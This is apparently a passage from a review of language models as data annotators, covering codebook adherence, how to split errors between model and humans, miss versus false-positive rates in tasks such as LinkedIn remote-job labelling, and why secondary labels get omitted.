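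Some of these errors may be due more to overlapping categories than to the language. One comment demands that someone be beaten with shoes. Its reference label is "violence", but the list also includes "harassment", "offensive" and "harmful", and the annotator may pick only one. A model that chose "harassment" would be marked wrong even though that label also fits. All 17 models are older than those in Ibrahim and Zaki's test, so the results don't measure how well current models label Bangla.

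### The everyday meaning of a label

A model can label many items correctly without following the codebook, because the everyday meaning of a label often leads to the same answer as its definition. Relying on the everyday meaning can cause errors when a project defines a word in its own way. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue. CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. An annotator who relies on the ordinary sense of "protest" will label such a rally the same way for both projects, so one of the labels will be wrong.

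Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether models follow a codebook. In one test, they added a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence in support of elephants to the document. An annotator who follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, a model had to give the right answer on all four combinations of original and altered text and codebook. Both models they tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly.

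They also replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or attached each name to another category's definition, and scores fell in both cases. In another trial, Mistral-7B did better with only the names than with names and definitions. Its individual mistakes fit this pattern. For example, it labelled a party's promise of more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry for welfare excludes education.

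The definitions do have some effect, though. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on news reports in which one party acts towards another. Under their codebook, a hunger strike counts as a threat when someone announces it, a protest when someone carries it out, and yielding when someone ends it. Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models had an average macro-F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for hard cases raised it to 0.633. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the everyday meanings of those two words were nearly enough, and the full codebook raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914.

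But the same models were sensitive to things that should not matter. When He, Brandt and colleagues listed the codebook's entries in reverse order, 21% of the labels changed. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.619 before and 0.625 after, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed. Scores fell below 0.2 when they swapped the label names, but their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models may have been following contradictory instructions.

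Ordinary test scores can't show which part of the prompt a model is using because, as *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) explains, the label's name, its definition and any labelled examples normally all point to the same answer. The tests above separate them, but only on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models probably follow definitions better, since most of the recent models that Nakamura and colleagues tested benefited from a clearer codebook.

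Even a model that follows definitions perfectly needs the researcher to define each category. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) points out that human annotators ask questions when a category is undefined, while a language model may apply it without raising the problem. The researcher then gets a full set of labels without having decided what they mean.

### Model error, human error or unclear rule

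Some disagreements are plainly model errors. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, had models label sentences as arguments for a proposal, arguments against it, or no argument. According to one sentence, lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are "not evidence of the failure of deterrence". This defends the death penalty, but GPT-4 missed the negation and labelled the sentence as an argument against it.

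Other cases depend on an unwritten rule. A sentence in the same data gives the cost of decommissioning a nuclear power plant as $300 million to $5.6 billion. The human annotators labeled it an argument against nuclear energy because the cost is so high. GPT-4 sometimes labeled it as only a statement of fact. Pietroń and colleagues count this as a model error, but the model's label would be right if a sentence had to state its conclusion to count as an argument.

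Codebooks can also contain contradictions. Tai and Li found one that defines assassination as deliberate targeting but also applies the label whenever someone finds a body with bullet wounds. Rereading such a case under the same rules can't resolve it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreements between models to find these gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol examines tutoring remarks to which other models gave conflicting labels and identifies the decision that the codebook leaves open. An expert then answers a short question about it, and the answer becomes a new rule.

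Human error is the remaining possibility, and Pietroń and colleagues tried to measure it. They took 200 sentences about the minimum wage, which crowd workers had labelled. GPT-4o disagreed with the human label on 31 of them and o3-mini on 35. Because the two models shared 20 of these disagreements, there were 46 disputed sentences in all, and the researchers read every one again:

| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
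|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the human label | 31 | 35 |
| Model right, human label wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Human label right, model wrong | 17 | 21 |
| Accuracy before the re-reading | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy with only these labels corrected | 91% | 87.5% |

Most disagreements were still the model's mistakes. But for GPT-4o, 42% of its supposed errors were errors in the reference labels.

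The corrected accuracies are too high, as Pietroń and colleagues warn. They re-read only sentences on which a model and the human label differed, so a correction could turn a model's error into a success but never the reverse. They did not look for sentences where the model and the annotators had agreed on the wrong label, and these still count as successes.

GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 169 sentences. If 5% of these shared labels were wrong, about eight of its successes would become errors, and its accuracy would fall from 91% to about 87%. If 13 (7.7%) were wrong, the gain would disappear. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that shared errors are very rare, because sentences on which people and models agree tend to be easier. Checking a random sample of those sentences would have tested this.

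Some of the 13 supposed human errors may also come from an unclear rule. GPT-4o was often judged right because it had answered "no argument" about a sentence that did not clearly take a side when read by itself. An annotator who imagined the sentence in a debate about the minimum wage could reasonably have chosen a side. Pietroń and colleagues had faulted GPT-4 for reading the example about nuclear costs too literally. They recommend that builders of such datasets publish their policy on borderline sentences.

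When a weaker model's label differs from a person's, the person is less likely to be the one who is wrong. Halterman and Keith read samples of Mistral-7B's output on three datasets and judged the reference label wrong for 4% to 10% of the texts, or about 6% to 19% of the cases the model had not got right. The tasks differ from the minimum-wage data, so the comparison is loose. But the pattern makes sense. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of its own while the errors in the reference labels remain, so it is less safe to assume that the human label is right when the two differ.

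### Can a formula divide the blame?

Re-reading takes time, so *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a statistical shortcut for labels on an ordered scale. Two new annotators label a small sample with the same instructions as the model, and their mistakes indicate how hard the task is. If people make a given type of mistake at rate h and the model makes it at rate m, the method attributes m × h / (h + m) to the task and the rest of m to the model. It calculates this separately for answers one step away from the reference label and for answers two or more steps away, which suggest a deeper misunderstanding.

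The team tried this on four education tasks, such as rating how grammatical a learner's sentence is. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four, and almost all of the improvement came from fewer errors attributed to the model. Errors attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models can do little about ambiguity in a task.

However, the formula produces much of this stability. Suppose that people are wrong on 10% of items and that a new model lowers the model error rate from 40% to 30%. The share attributed to the task falls only from 8% to 7.5%, while the share attributed to the model falls from 32% to 22.5%. These figures would be the same even if the new model improved only on the ambiguous items, because the formula uses overall error rates and doesn't account for whether people and the model got the same items wrong.

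The human rates are also rough, because the main results come from 20 items per task. The test with new annotators is still useful, because if careful people with only the written instructions often disagree with the reference label, a model's low score on that task is weak evidence against the model.

### Labels that are true but that the text does not support

A label can state a fact that isn't in the text. Suppose a codebook asks for a person's occupation as stated or implied in the text, and the text says only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. The correct label is "cannot determine". "Entertainment" is true of the famous singer, but nothing in the text supports it, and the text might be about someone else with the same name.

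Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, separate the two standards:

| | True of the famous person | Not true of the famous person |
|---|---|---|
| Text supports the label | Valid and true | Valid, but the text is wrong or about someone else |
| Text does not support the label | True but invalid | Invalid and false |

One study tested three models on short texts about 995 public figures and on copies in which an invented name replaced the famous one. When a text contradicted the facts, for example by calling a celebrity a plumber from Winnipeg, none of the models answered with what they remembered about the person instead. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also never filled in an occupation, age or country that the text didn't state.

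When a text included a famous person's name but not the detail being labelled, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the person's real occupation for 17.0% of texts, their age bracket for 14.9% and their country for 6.8%. It never did so when the same text had an invented name. Of the 359 labels it gave without support in the text, 354 (98.6%) were factually correct.

Almost all of them would therefore pass a check against an encyclopedia, and human checkers might also approve them if they recognised the name. The errors affect only people whom the model recognises, so a dataset labelled this way would contain more information about famous people than its texts do. This could make comparisons between groups less reliable.

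Pressure to be accurate made the problem worse. The rate for occupations rose from 17.0% to 25.7% with a warning in the prompt that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, and to 29.3% with a promised bonus for every specific answer.

Replacing names with a placeholder brought the rate to zero, and so did adding a reminder that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. However, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, even though the texts indicated gender through pronouns. Replacing the names raised accuracy to 100%, but in real data this requires software that can find the names reliably.

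A name can affect a model's ratings even when the model leaves missing facts blank. Wang and Song also asked for ratings of job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini 3.8 Flash had never filled in a missing occupation, but it rated applicants with a famous name 0.28 points higher on average.

People, too, may know things that are not in the text. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), a summary on the *American Journal of Political Science* website, reports that models can estimate parties' policy positions from their manifestos about as well as experts. The exception was decentralisation, on which parties avoid stating unpopular positions in their manifestos and the models' scores differed from the experts'. Experts may know a party's position from other sources, which makes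 their scores a better measure of what the party believes but a worse measure of what the manifesto says.

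## Do models miss items more often than they add wrong ones?

Which error is more common depends on the model and the task. Some models miss eight or nine items for every wrong one they add, while others assign twice as many labels as the reference contains. The same model can mostly miss items on one task and mostly add wrong ones on another. Pangakis and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 27 tasks, and on 20 of them its recall was higher than its precision, meaning it added wrong labels more often than it missed correct ones.

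Recall is above precision when false positives outnumber misses, and below it when misses outnumber false positives. Dividing one by the other gives

recall / precision = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = labels assigned / labels in the reference

A model that assigns fewer labels in total than the reference misses more than it wrongly adds, and one that assigns more does the opposite, so the comparison doesn't require matching individual labels. The totals also limit recall and precision. If the reference has 100 labels, a model that assigns 60 can't have a recall above 60%, and one that assigns 200 can't have a precision above 50%. But equal totals don't mean the labels are right, since a model can assign the right number of labels to the wrong items.

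### Remote jobs on LinkedIn

The most detailed account of a model that misses items more often than it adds wrong ones comes from an economics paper, *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026). Farahat used Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, to label 35,618 US job postings from LinkedIn as remote or not. The model was given each posting's title and description with one zero-shot yes/no question. Farahat used the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, rather than a written answer, and counted the posting as remote if "Yes" was above one half.

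LinkedIn also has a field in which employers can mark a job as remote, which served as the first reference:

| | Employer: remote | Employer: not remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: remote | 2,150 | 300 | 2,450 |
| Model: not remote | 2,637 | 30,531 | 33,168 |
| Total | 4,787 | 30,831 | 35,618 |

Accuracy is (2,150 + 30,531) / 35,618, or 91.8%, though answering "no" for every job would have been 86.6% accurate. Precision is 2,150 / 2,450, or 87.8%. The model wrongly flagged just under 1% of the jobs that weren't remote but missed 55% of the remote ones. There were almost nine misses for every false positive.

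A false-positive rate this low can still mean poor precision where remote jobs are rare. Farahat sorted the postings into ten equal groups by how likely the model was to flag jobs of that industry, experience level and work type. In the lowest group, it wrongly flagged 10 of 3,502 postings, or 0.3%. Those 10 errors made up 38% of the 26 postings it flagged there. Misses were still more common than false positives, as the model missed 44 of the group's 60 remote jobs. Across the ten groups, it missed between half and three quarters of the remote jobs.

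### How many of the misses were mistakes?

Employers don't always fill in the field correctly, so Farahat also audited 650 postings. Farahat and a second language model, Claude, each read them without seeing the pay or Qwen's label. 86% of Qwen's apparent false positives were remote according to the posting's text. Qwen's precision was about 95% when measured against the text.

On a second reading, only about 27% of the postings the model had apparently missed stated that the job was remote. Another 51% gave no information about where the employee would work, and the rest described hybrid or on-site jobs. The prompt had told the model to answer "No" if a posting did not indicate that the job was remote, so the model followed the prompt in about half of the apparent misses.

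Most of these postings, which didn't mention remote work in the title or description, gave their location simply as "United States". Employers had marked 98.6% of postings with that location as remote. When Farahat added a rule that counted such postings as remote, recall rose from 45% to 72%. Changing the model could not have achieved this as safely, because it was given only the title and description, not the location.

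However, the model still missed far more remote jobs than it wrongly added when judged against the text of the postings. The audit put the share of remote jobs at 12.7%, counting postings that didn't mention remote work as not remote. The model flagged only 6.9% of postings, so it can't have found much more than half of the remote jobs. Farahat estimates about 21 misses per false positive by this standard, more than before because most of the supposed false positives had proved correct. That ratio is rough, since the audit contained only 14 false positives. Some of the remaining misses arise because the auditors counted jobs that offered remote work as an option, while the prompt asked for fully remote jobs.

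When the model overlooked a clear statement that a job was remote, the posting tended to be long, with the statement in the middle, at the end or in a paragraph about benefits. It reliably found remote jobs when the posting said "this is a remote position" near the top. Among all the jobs employers had marked as remote, it missed 45% in the shortest fifth of postings, at about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 63% in the longest fifth, at about 1,500. Longer postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs. Within the ten groups, the remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than those it found.

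### What the misses did to the pay gap

Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than others in the same group. With the employers' own field, remote jobs paid about 16% more (0.150 log points, which are differences in the logarithm of pay). With the model's labels, they paid about 9% more (0.086 log points). A correction based on the audited postings put the gap at about 15% (0.137 log points), so the model's labels understated it by nearly 40%.

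Each missed remote job distorts the comparison twice. It drops out of the remote group, and it joins the group to which the remote jobs are compared. If the missed jobs are well paid, the first average falls and the second rises. Farahat shows that within any group of postings the gap measured from the labels is exactly

labelled gap = (1 − FDR − FOR) × true gap + κ₁Δ₁ + κ₀Δ₀

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged postings that aren't remote, and the false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged postings that are. Δ₁ is the average log pay of the remote jobs the model found minus that of the ones it missed. Δ₀ is the average log pay of the postings it wrongly flagged minus that of the ones it correctly left unflagged. The weights κ₁ and κ₀ depend on the error rates. When FDR and FOR are both small, κ₁ is close to the share of remote jobs missed, so if the model misses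 half of them, about half of Δ₁ enters the result.

In the group where remote work was rarest, the true pay gap between remote and non-remote jobs was 0.417. Mixing the two kinds of jobs through labeling errors is enough to reduce the gap to 0.251. The missed remote jobs also paid 0.306 more than the ones found, which lowers it by another 0.139. The false positives paid more than other non-remote jobs, which adds back 0.029. The resulting gap is 0.141, about a third of the true one.

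To see which errors mattered most over all the groups, Farahat repaired the labels in different ways, using the employers' field as the truth:

| Labels used | Estimated remote pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employers' field | 0.150 |
| Model's labels | 0.086 |
| Model's labels without the false positives | 0.077 |
| Model's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
| As many misses in each group, but chosen at random | 0.128 |

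Removing the misses eliminated the error, while removing the false positives didn't reduce it at all. In the last row, the number of misses is the same but the missed jobs are random. The gap rises from 0.086 to 0.128, so about two thirds of the understatement came from which jobs the model missed and one third from how many it missed.

A smaller part of the error comes from the regression's weights. The coefficient is a weighted average of two pay gaps, one for remote jobs (0.14 by the employers' field) and one that would apply to the other jobs (0.21). The smaller group's gap gets the larger weight. The model missed half the remote jobs, which made that group look even smaller and raised the weight on the remote jobs' gap from 0.81 to 0.92. This accounts for about a fifth of the understatement.

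A larger sample would not have fixed any of this, because it narrows the confidence interval without moving the estimate towards the truth. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the postings, none of the usual 95% intervals contained the correct value.

The exact size of the error is uncertain. If postings that don't state whether the job is remote count as not remote, the audited estimate has a 95% interval of 0.082 to 0.188, which just includes the model's 0.086. The employers' field is stronger evidence that the model's figure is much too low because it covers every posting, but the audit found that field unreliable in places.

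Misses don't always harm a regression more than false positives do. If 3% of items belong to the category and the model misses half of them, misses must outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1 to do more harm, provided the model's errors are unrelated to the outcome. If the outcome instead differs between found and missed items by half the size of the effect, as was typical here, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough.

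The study also covers only one dataset and one small model, with one prompt and one cut-off. With a cut-off below one half, Qwen would have found more remote jobs but wrongly flagged more of the others. On the same postings, a keyword search missed 1,919 remote jobs and wrongly flagged 2,982 others. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on human labels, missed 2,466 and wrongly flagged 2,729, partly because those labels also counted jobs with one day a week at home. The postings alone therefore don't explain Qwen's heavy tilt towards misses, which also depended on the model and its instructions.

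### A stronger model with 46 labels to choose from

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found more misses than additions, with a much stronger model. The study looked at "skills", packages of instructions and files that AI agents load for particular tasks. Developers often copy a published skill and change it. The team collected 1,220 records of such changes and had Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, label them using a list of 46 kinds of modification, such as adding a step to a procedure or translating the text. The model could assign several labels to a record, or none.

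Two of the researchers then checked 318 records, 293 of them randomly sampled, and agreed on corrected labels. In the random sample, they added 136 labels that the model had missed and removed 30 that it had wrongly assigned. Precision was 95.9% and recall 83.9%. Those rates imply that the model assigned about 740 labels, or 2.5 per record, compared with 2.9 per record after correction. According to Wu and colleagues, the missing labels were mainly secondary ones, so the model had typically assigned a record's main label.

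The other 25 records were all those outside the random sample that had at least one label the model had marked as low-confidence. On these, the researchers removed 25 labels and added two. The model therefore added too many labels where the evidence was weak and too few elsewhere. A team that audited only the doubtful labels would have concluded that the model mainly added wrong ones.

Both precision and recall are probably somewhat too high. The researchers started with the model's labels and explanations, and people who check a plausible list tend to leave it as it is. Wu and colleagues treat their precision as an upper bound for this reason. Recall may also be too high because a label that neither the model nor the researchers assigned doesn't count as a miss. The model had also drafted the categories, which should have made them easier for it to apply.

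This is only one project, and its 84% recall can't be compared directly with Qwen's 45% because the tasks differ. But it shows that even a frontier model can leave out four or five labels for every wrong one it assigns.

### Marking errors in texts

When marking stretches of text, the same model can mark too little in one task and too much in another. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave six models three such tasks. The first was to mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that other models had written from data. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test supplied the human annotations for this task. The second was to mark translation errors, with human annotations from professional translators. The third was to mark 18 propaganda techniques in news articles, with human annotations from trained experts.

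| Spans marked by | Texts written from data | Translations | News articles (propaganda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,981 | 2,090 | 1,439 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3,214 | 6,361 | 574 |
| GPT-4o | 2,284 | 4,866 | 246 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,865 | 3,782 | 803 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1,387 | 2,586 | 459 |
| o3-mini | 1,836 | 3,039 | 376 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2,517 | 2,181 | 1,864 |

All six models marked more errors in the translations than the translators did. In each of the other two tasks, which used texts written from data and news articles, five of the six marked fewer spans than people did. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, marked 145% as many spans as people in the translations, 62% as many in the texts written from data and 26% as many in the news articles.

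Counting spans can exaggerate how little a model marks, because annotators divide text differently. Llama marked only 40% as many propaganda spans as the experts, but its spans averaged 92 characters and theirs averaged 40. Multiplying the number of spans by their average length shows that Llama marked about 91% as much text as the experts. By the same calculation, GPT-4o marked 39% as much text as the experts and o3-mini 42%, so those two did mark much less.

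A total can also hide errors in both directions. In the texts written from data, GPT-4o marked fewer spans than people did, but it marked at least one span in 95% of the texts, compared with 71% for people. It must therefore have marked some texts where people marked nothing, and marked fewer spans than people did in at least some of the others.

To check the marked spans, the team read 18 from each model on the first and third tasks without knowing which model had produced them. On propaganda, 15 of o3-mini's 18 were fully correct. On the texts written from data, 10 of its spans were correct, none was plainly wrong, and the rest were partly right, in the wrong category or impossible to decide. GPT-4o had 5 correct and 10 wrong on the same task. The samples are small, but they are consistent with o3-mini marking spans cautiously and GPT-4o marking them carelessly.

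The human annotations in this comparison were no more accurate than the models'. The team checked 108 spans marked by crowd workers and judged 49 (45%) correct, compared with 49.5% for the models across the two tasks. Only 24% of the length of the models' correct spans overlapped with human spans of the same category. People and models were often finding different errors, so both must have missed many. Because about half the crowd's spans were wrong, the models' lower span count is weak evidence that they missed more real errors.

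Whether the model marked too many or too few items also depended on the prompt. In a trial on 84 texts, Llama 3.3 marked 2.4 spans per text with the standard prompt, which told annotators to skip anything they weren't sure about. Without the detailed guidelines, it marked 3.4. When asked to reason step by step first, it marked only 0.8, because it tended to produce arguments against errors it had already identified. Both changes lowered its agreement with the human annotations.

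In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), who had all worked on the span study, found a sharper contrast between two of these models. The models checked short promotional hotel summaries against longer descriptions for claims that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify. One set of crowd workers marked 320 errors and another marked 315. GPT-4o marked 556, often with a nonsensical reason, and Google's Gemma 3 marked 178. o3-mini marked very few, but they were accurate.

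GPT-4o marked more errors than people did here but fewer in the texts written from data, so the excess isn't a fixed tendency of the model. When Schmidtová and colleagues told the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct summary, the number of marked errors went up instead of down.

The crowd's own counts were too high. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, and when experts from the hotel company re-read a sample of the marked spans, slightly over half contained no error. GPT-4o therefore probably marked too many spans by a wider margin than it appears from the totals. Gemma 3 may have marked about the right number, but not necessarily the right spans, since its spans overlapped little with those of either set of workers.

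### The same sentences in different languages

For names of people, places and organisations, whether models miss more items than they wrongly add can depend on the language. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three models the guidelines that human annotators had used. On datasets containing the same 1,000 sentences translated into different languages, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generally tagged 30% to 90% more entities than the human annotators did. In English, GPT-5 Mini tagged 1,262 entities and the human annotators tagged 682. Even if the model matched all 682, its precision against the human annotations would be 54%.

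Blevins and colleagues suspect that the models tagged generic references, such as a mention of an organisation without its name. The third model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not tend to over-tag. It also had the highest average agreement with the human annotators, an F1 of about 0.50, compared with 0.74 among the annotators themselves.

On Hebrew and Korean, all three models tagged 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did, so their recall was at most 40% to 70%, even if every tag was right. The Korean dataset is one of the parallel ones, so subject matter can't explain why GPT-5 Mini and Gemini tagged too few entities in Korean and too many in English.

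Differences between the human annotators might explain part of it. People marked 1,172 entities in the Korean version of the 1,000 sentences, 1,150 in the Japanese, 1,110 in the Indonesian and 1,008 in the Czech. Translation can change how a sentence refers to someone, but it seems unlikely to remove a third or more of the names. If the English version contains about 1,000 entities, GPT-5 Mini's excess there would fall from 85% to about 26%, but the shortfall in Korean would remain.

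### Objects that aren't in the picture

Image tagging gives the clearest evidence of models adding too many labels. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that can read images. They tested it on MS-COCO, which has 80 categories of common objects, and on part of a harder collection, Objects365, with 251 categories. The model either picked all the objects it saw from a list of categories or answered a separate yes/no question about each category.

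| Dataset and prompt (8-billion-parameter model) | Precision | Recall | Labels assigned for each label in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, list | 65.6% | 94.8% | 1.44 |
| MS-COCO, yes/no questions | 75.8% | 91.7% | 1.21 |
| Objects365, list | 39.5% | 85.4% | 2.16 |
| Objects365, yes/no questions | 45.6% | 79.6% | 1.75 |

Recall was higher than precision every time, and this also held for a larger version of the model. Images in the Objects365 sample have an average of 6.3 labels, but the model assigned between 13 and 14 when given the list prompt.

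Xie and colleagues attribute part of the excess to the way a model writes a list. Each label depends on the ones before it, so after naming cars and a traffic light in a street scene, the model may add a bus that isn't there. With a separate yes/no question for each object, earlier answers can't influence the next one. But these questions also lead the model to answer "no" when an object is small or partly hidden, which lowers recall. On MS-COCO, they took almost 14 times as much computing time as the list.

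Ambiguous category names caused further false positives. In these datasets, "tie" means a necktie, but the word can also refer to anything knotted, and "marker" means only a marker pen. To reduce these errors, the team had the model pick candidates from lists and then check each one with a yes/no question that explained the category. This raised precision on Objects365 from 39.5% to 63.4% but lowered recall from 85.4% to 70.8%, bringing false positives and missed items much closer to balance.

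Some of the objects counted as absent may have been present. For certain categories in Objects365, an image classifier trained on the model's tags did better than one trained on human tags, which Xie and colleagues attribute to mistakes by the human annotators. If those annotators overlooked objects, the model's precision was higher than the table shows. On MS-COCO, which has more reliable labels, the model also added too many tags, but by a smaller margin.

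RAM++, a program built specifically for tagging images, missed many objects in the same MS-COCO images but seldom added wrong ones. Its recall was 55.1% and its precision was 89.2%, so annotators don't inevitably over-label these images.

### Does the form of the task decide the direction?

When every item must get exactly one label, misses and false positives are equal in number, because each error is a miss for the right category and a false positive for the wrong one. A model that over-uses some categories must therefore under-use others. The under-used categories may include the ones a researcher cares about, particularly if the model over-uses a fallback label.

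The evidence on the other forms is less settled:

| Form of task | Direction of the errors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about a text | GPT-4 usually added more; Qwen-2.5-7B missed far more on job postings | No general direction |
| Several labels per text | Claude Opus 4.8 missed more | One project and one model, with the opposite result on low-confidence records |
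| Marking errors or propaganda | All six models marked more than translators; most marked less than people on the other two tasks | No general direction, and weak human annotations |
| Marking names | Two of three models usually added more in the parallel datasets; all three marked too few in Hebrew and Korean | Direction depends on language and model |
| Several labels per image | Qwen3-VL added more | Consistent across two datasets, two model sizes and two prompts, but only one family of models |

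Results for images and texts differ most when an item can have several labels. Qwen3-VL added wrong objects when labeling images, while Claude Opus 4.8 left out labels when labeling texts. Many things besides the medium could explain this. Qwen chose from names of physical objects, while Claude chose from 46 definitions, each with a rule about the evidence it required and an instruction to prefer the most specific label that applied. With only one study of each kind, we can't tell which explanation is right.

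Telling a model to leave out doubtful cases, as Farahat and Kasner and colleagues did, can also make it miss more items. But the effect isn't predictable enough to rely on, as the request for leniency about hotel summaries showed.

Only Xie and colleagues changed the form of the task while keeping the items, categories and model the same. When they replaced a list with separate questions on MS-COCO, precision rose by 10 percentage points and recall fell by 3, but false positives still outnumbered misses.

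## Why are specific and secondary categories left out?

Most of the labels that Claude Opus 4.8 missed when it labelled changes to agent skills were secondary ones. Such omissions could come from the way a model writes a list, instructions that favour a fallback label, long inputs, or having many similar categories. Researchers have looked at what happens inside a model for only the first of these possible causes, and have mostly just counted omissions for the others.

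### One label at a time

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Before each token, it computes a score z for every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

This suits a task with one right answer. In a multi-label task, several labels can each be almost certainly correct, so their probabilities should be able to add up to more than 1.

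In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues recorded these probabilities while Llama 3 models listed the emotions or moral values in short texts. They also gave the models a task with factual answers, which was to track which objects were in which box. Each prompt contained ten labelled examples, so the tests weren't zero-shot.

Suppose a text reads, "I got the job in Oslo! I'll miss everyone here, and I'm scared of starting again." It expresses joy, sadness and fear. This text and the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the pattern they found.

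| | Joy | Sadness | Fear | All other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each emotion separately | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | near 0 |
| Model's first label | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Model's second label, after writing "joy" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The model writes "joy", then "fear", then ends the list. Both labels are right, so precision is 100%, but recall is 67% because sadness is missing. Sadness was the second most probable label at the first step, with a probability of 0.03. This low probability doesn't mean that the model detected little sadness in the text, because small differences in raw scores become large ratios between probabilities. The ratio is exp(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the raw scores, so joy needs a lead of only about 3.5 to be 32 times as probable as sadness.

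The larger Llama models and those with further training usually gave nearly all the probability to a single label at each step. The smallest version without further training gave its top label a probability of only around 40% on tweets.

The runner-up at a model's first step was a poor predictor of the second label it wrote. On tweets with 11 possible emotions, the two differed in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Once a model had passed over a runner-up, it usually never wrote that label, even when it went on to write others. This was true 78% to 90% of the time on the tweets and at least 90% of the time on the moral values. Combining the two tweet figures suggests that the first runner-up never appeared in roughly 40% to 60% of the lists that continued past the first label.

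The probabilities also did not indicate when a list was about to end. They were much the same for the last label as for earlier ones, and for some models the runner-up was more probable just before the list stopped. But these probabilities cover only the labels. A model ends its list by writing a closing bracket instead of a comma, and the probabilities of those two characters might indicate when it is about to stop.

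When Ma and colleagues changed how many of the ten examples in the prompt had several labels, the share of the models' answers with several labels changed roughly to match. This is the clearest evidence that something other than the text affects the number of labels. They suspect, but didn't test, that the models were trained mostly on single-label tasks, which would make one label the default when a prompt has no examples.

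They also tried to predict a model's later labels from its internal state when it wrote the first one. For the 70-billion-parameter model with instruction training, the F1 of these predictions on one emotion dataset was 0.86 for all labels but 0.44 for those after the first. On the tweets, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, so the model's state already contained considerable information about the later labels. The description "one at a time" therefore fits some tasks better than others.

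This is good evidence about how Llama 3 writes lists, but weaker evidence about why models leave labels out. A runner-up label that never appears is a miss only if it applies to the text, and the study doesn't count misses separately. Writing a list can also lead a model to add labels that don't apply. Qwen3-VL, for example, added objects that weren't in the picture because they fitted with those it had already named.

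### Instructions that favour the fallback label

A model may also leave out a category because of an instruction in its prompt. The four models in the Bengali study by Pramanik and colleagues labelled more than 58,000 social media comments for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "other" for topic, "neutral" for sentiment, and "no" for hatefulness and sarcasm when a comment was highly ambiguous or lacked context. The models' prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labelling where appropriate.

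People labelled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines. The table shows how many of the 500 got each label:

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Topic "other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

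According to Pramanik and colleagues, the models missed on average 79.9% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with some others in the paper. They also write that the models used "hateful" 0.20 times as often as people did and "sarcastic" 0.25 times as often, but the counts above give ratios of 0.30 and 0.39.

The ratios in the text are exactly 1 minus the miss rates. This suggests that the team calculated the miss rates from an earlier set of totals, without checking which comments each model had labelled. Even so, by the counts in the table, the models missed most of these comments, on average at least 70% of the hateful ones and 61% of the sarcastic ones.

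Claude's counts were much closer to people's for hatefulness, sarcasm and several topics, though it may have labelled different comments. It labelled 231 comments negative and people labelled 90, so at least 141 of its negative labels disagreed with the human labels.

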